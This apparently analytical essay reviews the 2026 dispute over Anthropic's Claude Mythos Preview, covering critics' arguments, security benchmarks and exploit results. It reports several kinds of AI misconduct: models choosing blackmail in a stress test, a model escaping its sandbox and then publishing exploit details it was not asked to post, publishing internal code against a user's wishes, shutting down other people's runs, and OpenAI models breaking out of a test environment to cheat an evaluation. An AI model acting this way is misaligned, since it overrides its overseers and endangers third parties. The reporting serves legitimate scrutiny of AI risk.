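| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

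Anthropic reported the study as a stress test. The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually give a model other options. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. A 96% rate in a stress test like this does not predict how often models would choose harm in ordinary offices.

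The study did contain a broader warning. The researchers took the similar results across developers as a sign of "a more fundamental risk" in models that act on their own, and asked what such agents would do when something stood in the way of their goals. This warning about the future gives no date or probability, so a year without incidents can't refute it, and it is also hard to give Anthropic credit if something goes wrong.

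Sacks said that the researchers had prompted the model more than 200 times to get the result they wanted. He gave no source for the number, but the general point is fair. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a LessWrong post defending the study, says that the scenarios took "hundreds of iterations to develop". Those iterations went into writing the scenario, and once it was finished, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail nearly every time. Sacks's wording could mislead readers into thinking that the model refused 200 times and gave in once. The LessWrong post argues that an artificial scenario is good enough for the study's purpose, which was to learn whether the behaviour exists and what brings it out.

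The best support for Sacks comes from a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the study was meant to give the team something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). So Sacks was right that Anthropic wanted the study to make an impression. But the company published the study's design and limits along with the result, so it wasn't a hoax.

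Sacks also claimed that nobody had seen a model blackmail anyone in the real world, although open-weight models had by then caught up with Claude Opus 4. PCWorld (2026) similarly wrote in May that Claude does not spontaneously attempt such crimes, "or at least not in everyday use". Neither Sacks nor PCWorld searched systematically for cases, and blackmail victims have reason to keep quiet, but the claim is probably right about common behaviour. Anthropic, however, had not predicted that office assistants were about to start blackmailing people, which is the prediction this claim would count heavily against.

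*'Maybe me too'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a later explanation for the result, that Claude had learned to blackmail from online stories about evil AI. It also reports that Elon Musk accepted some of the blame. If the explanation is correct, the model was partly imitating those stories, and an ordinary inbox is less likely to prompt it to blackmail.

The broader warning has held up better. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The AI agents did real harm without a person directing the attack, although the incident did not involve blackmail and came three months after Sacks spoke.

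### How much a bad record should matter

If Anthropic did have a long record of false alarms, how far should that lower belief in its next warning? The numbers in this example are invented.

If you think, before any warning, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the odds are 1 to 4. A careful company would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Its warning is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it multiplies the odds by nine. An alarmist company would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, so its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

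If an outside laboratory then tests the model and gets a result that is 20 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, that result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 20, whoever gave the warning.

| Source of the warning | Chance of danger before the outside test | Chance after the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 69% | 98% |
| Alarmist company | 27% | 88% |
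| Nobody | 20% | 83% |

The company's record changes the estimated probability of danger by 42 percentage points before the test and by about 10 after it. Even someone who ignored the company altogether would then put the probability at 83%.

The calculation works only if the test is independent. If Anthropic chooses which results to show, its record should lower trust in those results too, and in the first days after 7 April the company had selected nearly all the evidence. By 17 April, Boak and O'Brien could quote Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had evaluated the model and found it a "step up" from earlier ones. Sacks's argument about coding skill didn't depend on Anthropic's honesty either, so he could distrust the company and believe the warning without contradicting himself.

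Ingram points out that people who cite the fable of the boy who cried wolf usually forget that the wolf does come in the end. Ingram also describes a post by Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales about SATAN, a network-testing tool. In 1995 people compared its release to mailing automatic rifles to random addresses, but Wales says none of the predicted disasters followed. Ingram accepts the point but doubts that a tool from 1995 is a good guide to AI, which works much faster.

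### From "regulatory capture" to Fable 5

Sacks had been attacking Anthropic for six months before the Mythos announcement. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and policy chief, wrote in an October 2025 essay on technological optimism and fear that the industry was growing powerful systems "that we do not fully understand". Sacks, then AI czar, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic used fear to obtain strict rules that it could easily follow and smaller competitors could not. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

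Amodei replied a week later with a long post about "inaccurate claims". According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025), he stressed that Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration on key areas of AI policy and had praised some of its executive orders. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", while disclosing that his firm had invested in it, and that Sacks called Hoffman a funder of "dirty tricks" against the president. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* made the same charge against Sacks, because he had made much of his own fortune by investing in tech companies while he helped set policy for them.

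In late March 2026, the week he left his post as czar, Sacks called Anthropic "a political operation" that could be "quite ruthless", according to Benzinga. After the launch, an unnamed administration official similarly complained in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that Anthropic was successfully using "fear tactics" to win friends in the government. The company had much to gain from such friends because the Pentagon had barred it from contracts.

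Clark said that week that Mythos Preview was not a "special model", that other companies would have similar systems within months, and that Chinese open-weight models would follow 12 to 18 months after that. These statements do not sound much like a sales pitch. Later in the spring, Sacks came to agree that other companies would soon have similar systems. He said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos in security skills and that every leading model would do so within six months, according to SOURCE // NEWS.

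In June Sacks made the opposite criticism of Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5, which he described as a commercial version of a Mythos-class model. A dispute over the model's safeguards led to export controls, and *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) then reported that Anthropic had taken its models offline. According to Coinlive, Sacks said that Anthropic had called the weakness in the safeguards "not serious" while the government and testers disagreed, and that a company which preached "safety first" had not acted on it.

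Anthropic said that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". A jailbreak is a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company said it had tested Fable 5 with outside researchers before release, and that it tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the security expert Katie Moussouris argued that any complete fix would also make the model less useful to defenders.

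Sacks's June complaint makes the comparison with the boy who cried wolf harder to sustain, because he assumes in it that a model of this class is dangerous enough for weak safeguards to matter. He could defend both complaints by saying that Anthropic talks up danger when it helps sales and plays it down when it threatens them, but that is again an argument about motive.

By August, Sacks had returned to the subject of regulatory capture. On All-In, the investor Gavin Baker relayed a second-hand claim that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic". Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it himself.

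Amodei answered the older charge in a post on X that Kahn describes. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the laws it had supported, he said, exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or covered only the most advanced models. Anyone can look up these exemptions, which makes this a better reply than a statement of good intentions. He also wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

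Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and would hold the United States back in its competition with China. He said Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize". Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has some AI laws stricter than America's.

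## What security practitioners found missing in the published evidence

Altman and Sacks argued from Anthropic's motives and record, while security practitioners argued mostly from what the company had published. Some doubted the model itself, because the flaws it found seemed minor or its scores seemed only a little better than before. Others thought Anthropic had reported its tests in too little detail for anyone to judge the model, which could be true even if the model did everything the company claimed. A third complaint was that attackers seldom need new flaws, and defenders already know of more than they can fix.

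### Missing comparisons

In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools. She also objected that it gave no false-positive rates, which would show how often the model reports flaws that do not exist. She said experts could not check the claims because Anthropic had withheld the model, without even a limited release for independent evaluation. Henry Ajder, another expert in the article, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and thought the claims substantial.

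Davi Ottenheimer, writing on flyingpenguin, counted seven pages on security in the 244-page system card. Those pages contain no total for zero-days, no CVE numbers and no severity scores on the standard 0-to-10 CVSS scale. Anthropic did not name the outside security testers there, although it named two organisations that tested the model before release, METR and Epoch AI, in the chapter on automating AI research.

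The page count is right but doesn't show much, because the card covers all of Anthropic's tests and refers readers to the separate technical post for results on real software. Ottenheimer also noticed that the card never mentions "thousands" of vulnerabilities, and wrongly concluded that the researchers had not put their names to a figure the communications staff used in the headline. The figure is in the technical post, which has 26 named authors.

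Checking both documents against the critics' list gives this result:

| Information | System card, security pages | Technical post |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of earlier Claude models | Yes | Yes |
| An earlier model's results on the OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches | No | No |
| Comparison with existing tools | No | Only examples of flaws the tools had missed |
| False-positive rate | No | None found in FFmpeg, no overall rate |
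| Severity of the findings | No | Model's ratings checked on 198 reports |
| CVE numbers for new flaws | No | One, for FreeBSD |
| Names of outside security testers | No | No |

The most relevant existing tools are fuzzers, such as OSS-Fuzz, which test programs with random input. Ottenheimer found no mention of fuzzers in the system card and took this as a sign that Anthropic did not know the field. But Carlini and colleagues discuss fuzzers at several points in the technical post, recalling that people once feared they would help attackers and that they are now an essential tool for defenders.

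They also explain how the FFmpeg flaw survived years of fuzzing. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no owner". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number. But if a frame is deliberately built with 65,536 slices, one of them does, and the program then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. Random files will almost never contain such a frame, but someone reading the code can see that a real slice could get the number reserved for "no owner". According to Platformer, automated tests had missed the flaw five million times.

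This is good evidence that the model can find flaws that fuzzers miss, but it doesn't show which of the two finds more for the same money. Nobody reported what a fuzzer would have found in FFmpeg for $10,000, or how many flaws found by fuzzers the model would have missed. Ottenheimer points out that OSS-Fuzz passed 10,000 vulnerabilities years ago and finds roughly 4,000 issues a quarter. A total in the thousands is therefore not unprecedented by itself.

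Khlaaf's objection is much weaker against the claims about exploits, because fuzzers don't write exploits. Fuzzers had found the initial flaws used in both of the Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail.

The published evidence on the famous flaws also lacks the comparison I'd expect first, which is with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities "almost everywhere we looked" and that Mythos Preview finds more and worse ones, but they do not report giving Opus 4.6 the same thousand runs on OpenBSD. The closest comparison is their test on the OSS-Fuzz projects, where both models searched under the same conditions. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, and only Mythos Preview gained full control of any program. On these results, Mythos Preview improved far more at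 exploiting flaws than at finding them, though it improved at both.

### False alarms

Schneier and Lie called the published results "a highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model had flagged sound code, because researchers testing similar models had found that those that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent bugs in patched code.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a serious problem, because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the others will produce about 500 false reports. Only about one report in fifty will be real, and a skilled person will have to work out which ones.

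Anthropic partly addressed the question of false positives. A standard tool can confirm memory errors, and Carlini and colleagues had not encountered a false report in FFmpeg, but they had no such check for logic errors. The 198 reviewed reports do not provide a false-positive rate, because the 89% figure measures agreement about severity and the post does not state how many reports the reviewers rejected as false. In May Anthropic published a true-positive rate, but Ottenheimer pointed out that it covers only the findings that people had checked, about 8% of the 23,019.

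Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an unnamed friend in cybersecurity who didn't doubt some of the results but thought the test conditions and the human role were unclear. Carlini and colleagues state in their post that nobody helped with the FreeBSD work after the first request, but they are less clear about browsers. The model found the browser flaws and built the first stage of the attack alone. They then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity", and one result was a web page that could write to the core of a visitor's operating system. Near the top of the post, they credit the model with a browser attack that escaped the sandbox, without mentioning any help.

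### Ottenheimer's reading of the tests

Ottenheimer mainly criticized the Firefox test, and much of that criticism is correct because the test left out the sandbox and nearly all the successes depended on two flaws. Ottenheimer concluded that without those flaws, Mythos Preview was indistinguishable from the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 "within any reasonable confidence interval".

The figures do not support this. The two models produced full exploits in 11 and 2 of 250 attempts each, or 4.4% and 0.8%. If the attempts were independent, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Many attempts started from similar crashes, so they weren't fully independent, and that comparison alone is weak evidence. But Ottenheimer left out the partial successes. Counting those, Mythos Preview succeeded about seven times as often as Sonnet 4.6.

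Ottenheimer also argued that Sonnet 4.6 could already pick out the best flaws, so the new model's only advantage was "mechanical follow-through" in writing the exploit. Anthropic's point about Sonnet was a guess from a few transcripts. Even if the guess is right, writing the exploit is the skill that Anthropic said had improved most.

The other broad conclusion on flyingpenguin was that the model succeeds only where defences are absent. This was based on the outside tests in the system card, in which the model took over a simulated company network that had outdated software, reused passwords and no one monitoring it. The model failed on a network that imitated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current patches. Anthropic published these limitations itself. However, the testers had an early version of the model, and its results were still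 improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

The technical post has some evidence that the model can defeat well-defended systems. Carlini and colleagues write that their exploits ran on a "fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled", and they report nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined flaws to take full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account. But the "fully hardened" description can't include the Firefox test. In FreeBSD, the usual protections didn't apply to the faulty code. The two Linux exploits they explain in full need a permission that most hardened machines switch off. Most of the stronger examples were still secret. So in April the public had little evidence either way about well-defended systems, and Ottenheimer treated that lack of evidence as a finding that the model fails against them.

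On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each task and the other models thirty. Ottenheimer mistakenly thought this favoured Mythos Preview. Fewer attempts make an average less certain but do not raise it. The difference matters little anyway, since Anthropic had already called the benchmark too easy to be informative.

Ottenheimer replied to a reader's accusation of cherry-picking by saying that the article had never denied that the model had improved. Ottenheimer objected to the gap between "incremental improvement on undefended targets" and a danger that justified withholding the model. This position is more defensible than the article's own phrase, "ALL marketing and basically no evidence".

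### Incremental progress

Cal Newport called Mythos's gain on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, "solid incremental progress" rather than a nightmarish leap. Mythos scored 83.1%, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Newport added that the ability to find and exploit flaws was not new. GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given in a 2024 study, and Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days.

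The gap on CyberGym may be even smaller than Newport thought. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a later, corrected score of 74% for Opus 4.6. But Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the tasks are described too vaguely to solve, and it suspects that the best models have reached the benchmark's practical limit, in which case CyberGym couldn't show a large jump in ability.

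CyberGym also tests only an early part of an attack. A model passes by making the faulty program crash, but an exploit requires many more steps after that. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model with a 67% chance of getting each one right will finish about 2% of the time, while a model with an 83% chance will finish about 16% of the time. CyberGym scores don't measure the chance of success at each step, but the example shows how steady progress on short tasks can look like a sudden jump on long ones.

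Anthropic's April post already contained the leap, in the Firefox results and in its statement that Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero at building exploits unaided. Newport mentioned the Firefox attack only to report a researcher's complaint that the test had switched off common protections. Better tests followed on 22 May, when Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported results on two new benchmarks from academic researchers:

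- **ExploitGym** gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. With the optional protections off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.
- **ExploitBench** uses 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, with its protective sandbox on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so even once in the same set-up.

Anthropic ran its own models in both, and ExploitBench's makers verified the results there. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. It could not tell whether the model was also ahead at finding flaws, because no benchmark of that skill was still hard enough and the rise in reported flaws after April might reflect the money spent looking for them. Newport's word "incremental" may therefore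 be fair for finding flaws, but it is wrong for exploiting them.

Newport also had less supporting evidence than it appeared. He took several reactions from Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic* and listed two reports that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. A reader pointed out that both reports described the same experiment, by the company AISLE.

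### What it costs to find a flaw

According to Red Hot Cyber, Marcus Hutchins made an economic argument, noting that the OpenBSD flaw was a null pointer dereference, an error in which a program tries to use a memory address that points nowhere. Such an error usually causes only a crash. He also thought the $20,000 figure reflected the price of tokens, not the cost of running the machines.

The technical post supports Hutchins on the crash, and adds that this was the most critical flaw from a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Hutchins was judging the damage, but a flaw with modest effects can still be hard to find, and the search impressed Carlini and colleagues. This flaw required a number to be below one limit and above another at the same time. That looks impossible, but it can happen when the number is so far out of range that the computer's subtraction changes sign.

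He argued more broadly that flaws like this stay in software because few people have a reason to look for them. George Hotz, a programmer famous for breaking the iPhone's locks, made a similar argument. On this view, Anthropic found flaws because it paid for a search, and a human team with the same budget might have done as well.

*Mythos*, by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, argues that $20,000 is probably close to the market price of such a flaw, and that models will get cheaper while skilled labour gets more expensive. Semgrep concedes that the figure leaves out the time people spent analysing the results. The two Linux exploits cost less, at under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took no more than a day.

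The incentive argument explains well why a bug could go unfound in OpenBSD for 27 years, but I don't think it is reassuring. If flaws survive because searching for them takes more effort than it is worth, then a tool that greatly reduces the effort removes what kept them hidden, for attackers as well as defenders.

### Finding and fixing

David Lindner, the 25-year industry veteran in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, said that companies find vulnerabilities every day and have "a pile of them that we just don't fix". He thought more discoveries would not change anything, and pointed to Anthropic's own statement that more than 99% of its findings had no patch. A day later, *Anthropic’s Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (Goldman, 2026) discussed the same gap between finding vulnerabilities and fixing them. Ottenheimer agreed that the hard part is deciding what to fix and getting it fixed, and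 complained that Anthropic had given no figures on whether its partners were patching any faster.

In April, the 99% figure was poor evidence that maintainers were slow to fix flaws. Anthropic had been testing the model for only about a month, and its contractors checked reports before sending them out, so maintainers had not yet heard about many of the flaws.

The general point about fixing is well founded, but it doesn't support Lindner's conclusion. If patching is the bottleneck, a model that finds more flaws and also writes exploits cheaply makes the defender's position worse, because a defender has to deal with every flaw and an attacker needs only one. Lindner himself expected China to have a similar model in five or six months. Carlini and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the same facts and urged companies to install updates faster, because a published patch shows attackers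 where the flaw was.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, told KQED that AI can both find flaws and write patches for them, and that the industry was trying to repair its software before adversaries got to those flaws.

### The practitioners who were alarmed

Stamos was among the most worried. He told Platformer that Project Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary", and that open-weight models would take about six months to catch up at finding bugs. After that, he expected every ransomware gang to be able to find flaws and turn them into weapons at little cost. A gang that runs a model on its own machines leaves no record with an AI company, so the police would have little to trace.

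He described two possibilities and did not claim to know which was more likely. If AI has moved just one step beyond human ability, there is a huge but finite stock of flaws, and defenders can work through it. If each new model finds kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, defenders will never finish.

Anthony Grieco, the security chief at Cisco, said that AI had crossed a threshold and that there was "no going back". Cisco was a launch partner, and his statement came with the announcement. Stamos, an executive at a security company, also had a commercial interest, as did several of the sceptics. Zach Lewis, who runs information security at a health sciences university in St. Louis, had less of a commercial interest. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that attackers would no longer need a background in coding, because an agent could write the code for them.

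Within six days, three security organisations, CSA, SANS and OWASP, had also published an emergency briefing on becoming "Mythos-ready". It credited about 250 security chiefs. Contributors included Bruce Schneier and Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency. Ottenheimer complained on flyingpenguin that the briefing repeated the 181 exploits and the 72% success rate but never mentioned the fall to 4.4%. If so, that is a real fault, and it shows how experts can repeat a figure without its qualifications. But the briefing's advice did not depend on that one number, because it also cited earlier results from other companies' AI systems.

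Most of these warnings were forecasts by experienced people, few of whom had used the model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and called it "a real step forward". Cloudflare found it hard to make a clean comparison with the general-purpose models it had used before, because it considered Mythos Preview a different kind of tool. Cloudflare got its access through Glasswing, but its account is better evidence than a launch-day endorsement because it reports on the company's own code.

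### Hutchins against two colleagues

In May the security company Expel put Hutchins in a debate with its chief technology officer, Greg Notch, and its director of threat operations, James Shank. *Claude Mythos and AI exploit development* (Garrison, 2026) contains the transcript.

Hutchins said that he had not been able to try Mythos and preferred to discuss what he could examine himself. He thought it was probably an advance, but that Anthropic had published little on how it compared with Opus. The April documents included a direct comparison of the two models on exploits, so his criticism is too harsh there, but it is about right for the search for new flaws in programs like OpenBSD.

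Notch and Hutchins disagreed most about who would benefit. Notch worried first that the best attackers could have a hundred times as many exploits, along with software to use them at scale. He also worried that those one tier below would gain abilities they had never had. Hutchins answered that ordinary criminals don't want exploits, because tricking people into giving up their passwords is easier. He guessed from Expel's records that about 99% of attacks began with stolen identities, phishing or something similar. He conceded that the best zero-days might come within reach of poorer governments that could not afford them before.

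Notch accepted that stolen passwords were still the easiest way in. But he expected attackers to switch methods when prices changed, as they had moved from exploits to passwords when companies moved their systems to the cloud. The 99% figure reflects what attackers chose when exploits were expensive, so it isn't enough to predict what they will do when exploits are cheap.

Notch and Hutchins also disagreed about patches. When Microsoft publishes its monthly updates, an attacker can compare the old and new files to find the flaws that were fixed. Notch said that with an AI model even he could now do this, while large companies might need weeks or months to install the update. Hutchins replied that good exploit developers needed only about a day even before AI. Carlini and colleagues put the usual time at days to weeks, and their model's two documented Linux exploits each took a day or less.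 Even if Hutchins is right about experts, non-experts could work as fast with the model for a couple of thousand dollars.

Hutchins's best argument was that software can detect attacks that use a zero-day, because the techniques for exploiting one are mostly not new. Many exploits, for instance, fill a computer's memory with copies of the same data, and software can watch for that. Notch said the industry had largely failed to build such detectors because they raise too many false alarms. Hutchins agreed that they were missing, but blamed a lack of demand, because few organisations faced a zero-day until recently. Carlini and colleagues describe the model's techniques as well understood, which fits Hutchins's account.

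Shank took a middle position. He thought the model changed the speed and cost of attacks but not their nature, and that it would help defenders more than attackers because defenders know their own networks. People at companies with access had told him that it had not produced an "onslaught" of new flaws where other AI models were already checking the code. His account was second-hand, but Notch had heard much the same. All three recommended basic security practices, and Notch wanted them carried out faster.

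### Schneier in April and June

Schneier's April essay with David Lie was mainly about reporting and control. They wrote that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, and called its decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". But they doubted that roughly 50 large companies could find everything that mattered. Models do best on code similar to what they were trained on, so they expected Mythos Preview to be weakest on medical devices, industrial controls and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for that weakness, but Anthropic's engineers might not be able to. They asked for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic researchers.

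By 8 June, Schneier (2026) was much harsher, calling the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He was glad it was finding vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but puzzled that almost none had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also called the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "just not true".

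Schneier's complaint about the missing details is the same as in April, and still fair. His statement about other models is new and goes further. In April he and Lie wrote that it was unclear how much of an advance the model was, and in his June post he gives no test that would settle it. Three days after that post, Epoch AI looked at the public evidence and still found the question open. One of Schneier's readers objected that he could not know the claim was false without the data he said Anthropic was withholding. Schneier also wrote only about finding flaws, and did not discuss the exploit results Anthropic had published two weeks before his post.

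## The sandbox-escape email and why it was mocked

While security practitioners argued about flaws, exploits and test scores, several news outlets led with a story about an email and a sandwich. The story comes from the system card's chapter on alignment, not its seven pages on security. The alignment chapter covers whether the model does what its developers and users want.

### What happened in the test

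Anthropic's researchers put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in a sandbox, a secured computer that should have let it reach only a few chosen online services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher running the test. Anthropic reports that the model built a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit", gained broad internet access and sent the message. It also posted details of the exploit on several websites that were public but hard to find.

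The simulated user had asked the model to escape the sandbox and send the message. The model made the posts without being asked, which Anthropic calls a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

A footnote describes the limits of the escape. The model was running on a separate system, which also held its weights. Anthropic writes that the model did not show it could reach any internal systems or its own weights. It would need the weights to run independently of the company. Anthropic does not say in the footnote whether the model tried to reach either.

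According to another footnote, the researcher learned of the escape from "an unexpected email" while eating a sandwich in a park. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* identifies him as Sam Bowman, an Anthropic safety researcher, and describes the request to break out as a check on the container's security.

The story is a poor measure of the model's skill, because Anthropic did not describe how well it had secured the sandbox. Outside testers found that an early version was very good at escaping from sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes, but failed against a properly configured one. Two days after the announcement, Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours went well beyond this evidence in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (Wiblin, 2026), arguing that a model with enough access to be useful could probably break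 out of any software container.

### How the story changed in the press

On 8 April, Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) summarised the incident under the label "Hack + brag". The summary mentioned the escape and the posts but not the instruction to escape, so a reader would naturally assume the model had decided to break out by itself.

Other versions went further. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* said the model "defied security parameters" and emailed the researcher to brag about it. The same article quoted the system card at length, including the words "as requested", which correct that account. It also said the model attacked an AI grader "in an act of revenge" and credited Axios, which had reported the attack but not a revenge motive. An article on the Chinese portal NetEase wrongly said of the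 email, "No one told it to do this."

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) gave the escape as the reason Anthropic withheld the model. Anthropic mainly cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and the version that escaped was not the final one.

"Bragging" is a loose but understandable word for the posts, since Anthropic thought the model was trying to demonstrate its success. There is no basis for applying the word to the email, because the system card doesn't reproduce the message or describe its tone.

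Anthropic's own wording probably caused some of the confusion. The passage reports that the model succeeded and then "went on to take additional, more concerning actions". It next describes the exploit and the requested email, and then the posts. Someone reading quickly could take all three as the model's own idea, although the passage's heading refers to a "requested sandbox escape". The word "unexpected" also suggests that nobody asked for the email, but the researcher could have requested it and still been surprised to get it if he doubted that the model would get out.

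### The ridicule

An obvious reply to the retellings was that the model had done what it was told. People who knew this could also suspect that Anthropic had included the story for publicity.

In *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, the journalist Frank Landymore reported the instruction correctly but was still suspicious. Landymore wrote that withholding the model could be responsible development or "an expertly-executed hype maneuver", and noted that Anthropic, in the same document, called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of its models. Landymore saw this as typical of a company that wants to be known both for its caution and for having uniquely dangerous technology.

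Anthropic explains that apparent contradiction by comparing models to mountain guides. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. Similarly, users give a more capable model more access and watch it less closely, so its rare mistakes can do more harm. The argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on the sandbox story.

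The commentator Mo Bitar, whom Newport quotes, compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's yearly iPhone launches. He joked that Apple resells the same product with minor improvements, and that Anthropic does the same with existential dread. Newport's article does not mention the email, but a story about a machine emailing a man in a park fits the joke well.

The sandwich made the story memorable but added no evidence about the model's abilities. If it was meant as publicity, a footnote on page 55 of the system card was an odd place for it, though Anthropic could have guessed that reporters would find it. More seriously, the researcher learned of the escape through the model's email, which suggests that no alarm had reached him first.

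The AI Commons' unsigned newsletter post *The Anthropic scam?* contains the fullest version of the mockery. It argues that a researcher who felt able to go out for lunch was not facing a dangerous breach, and that the model "did exactly what it was asked to do — and a little more". It wrongly claims that the researchers had told the model to find ways of demonstrating its success, which would have covered its public posts. According to the system card, they told it to send one researcher a message. The newsletter also quotes the email as "I'm out", although the system card does not give its text.

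Such inventions were easier to make because Anthropic published its account of the test without a log. It had good reason to keep the exploit secret, but it could have published the instruction given to the model. The exact wording matters because "prove that you got out" could be read to include posting on public websites more easily than "message the researcher" could. Without the wording, readers had to trust Anthropic's judgement that the model hadn't been asked to make the posts.

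### What the unrequested posts showed

The escape is informative even though the model was told to attempt it, just as a client learns that its defences failed when hired penetration testers break in. But the escape is evidence about the model's ability, whereas the posts are evidence about its behaviour, because its task did not require them. The posts were also potentially harmful, since a public description of a working exploit can help an attacker.

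At the time, Wiblin described the escape and the email as things the model had seemingly been asked to do, and called the posts more worrying. In late April, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* grouped the posts with two other incidents from the system card. In one, the model published internal code against the user's wishes. In the other, a researcher asked it to stop one test run and it shut down other people's runs as well.

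These cases make it harder to dismiss the posts as an isolated incident. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. The company had reviewed the first version for 24 hours before giving it to staff on 24 February, and admits that it did not know at the time how much risk the model posed. Anthropic concluded that the model had been trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

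The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, added the case on 30 July. Its entry, *Incident 1613* (2026), covers only the posts. The editors expressly excluded the instructed escape and the requested email, so they accepted the mockers' main point but still considered the posts worth recording. The entry relies on Anthropic's account without independent confirmation.

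### Models that reached real systems

By the time of that entry, the joke looked misguided, because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that two models had broken out of a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) identifies the evaluation as ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks but had also cut the models off from the internet. The models' task was to write exploits and did not include escaping.

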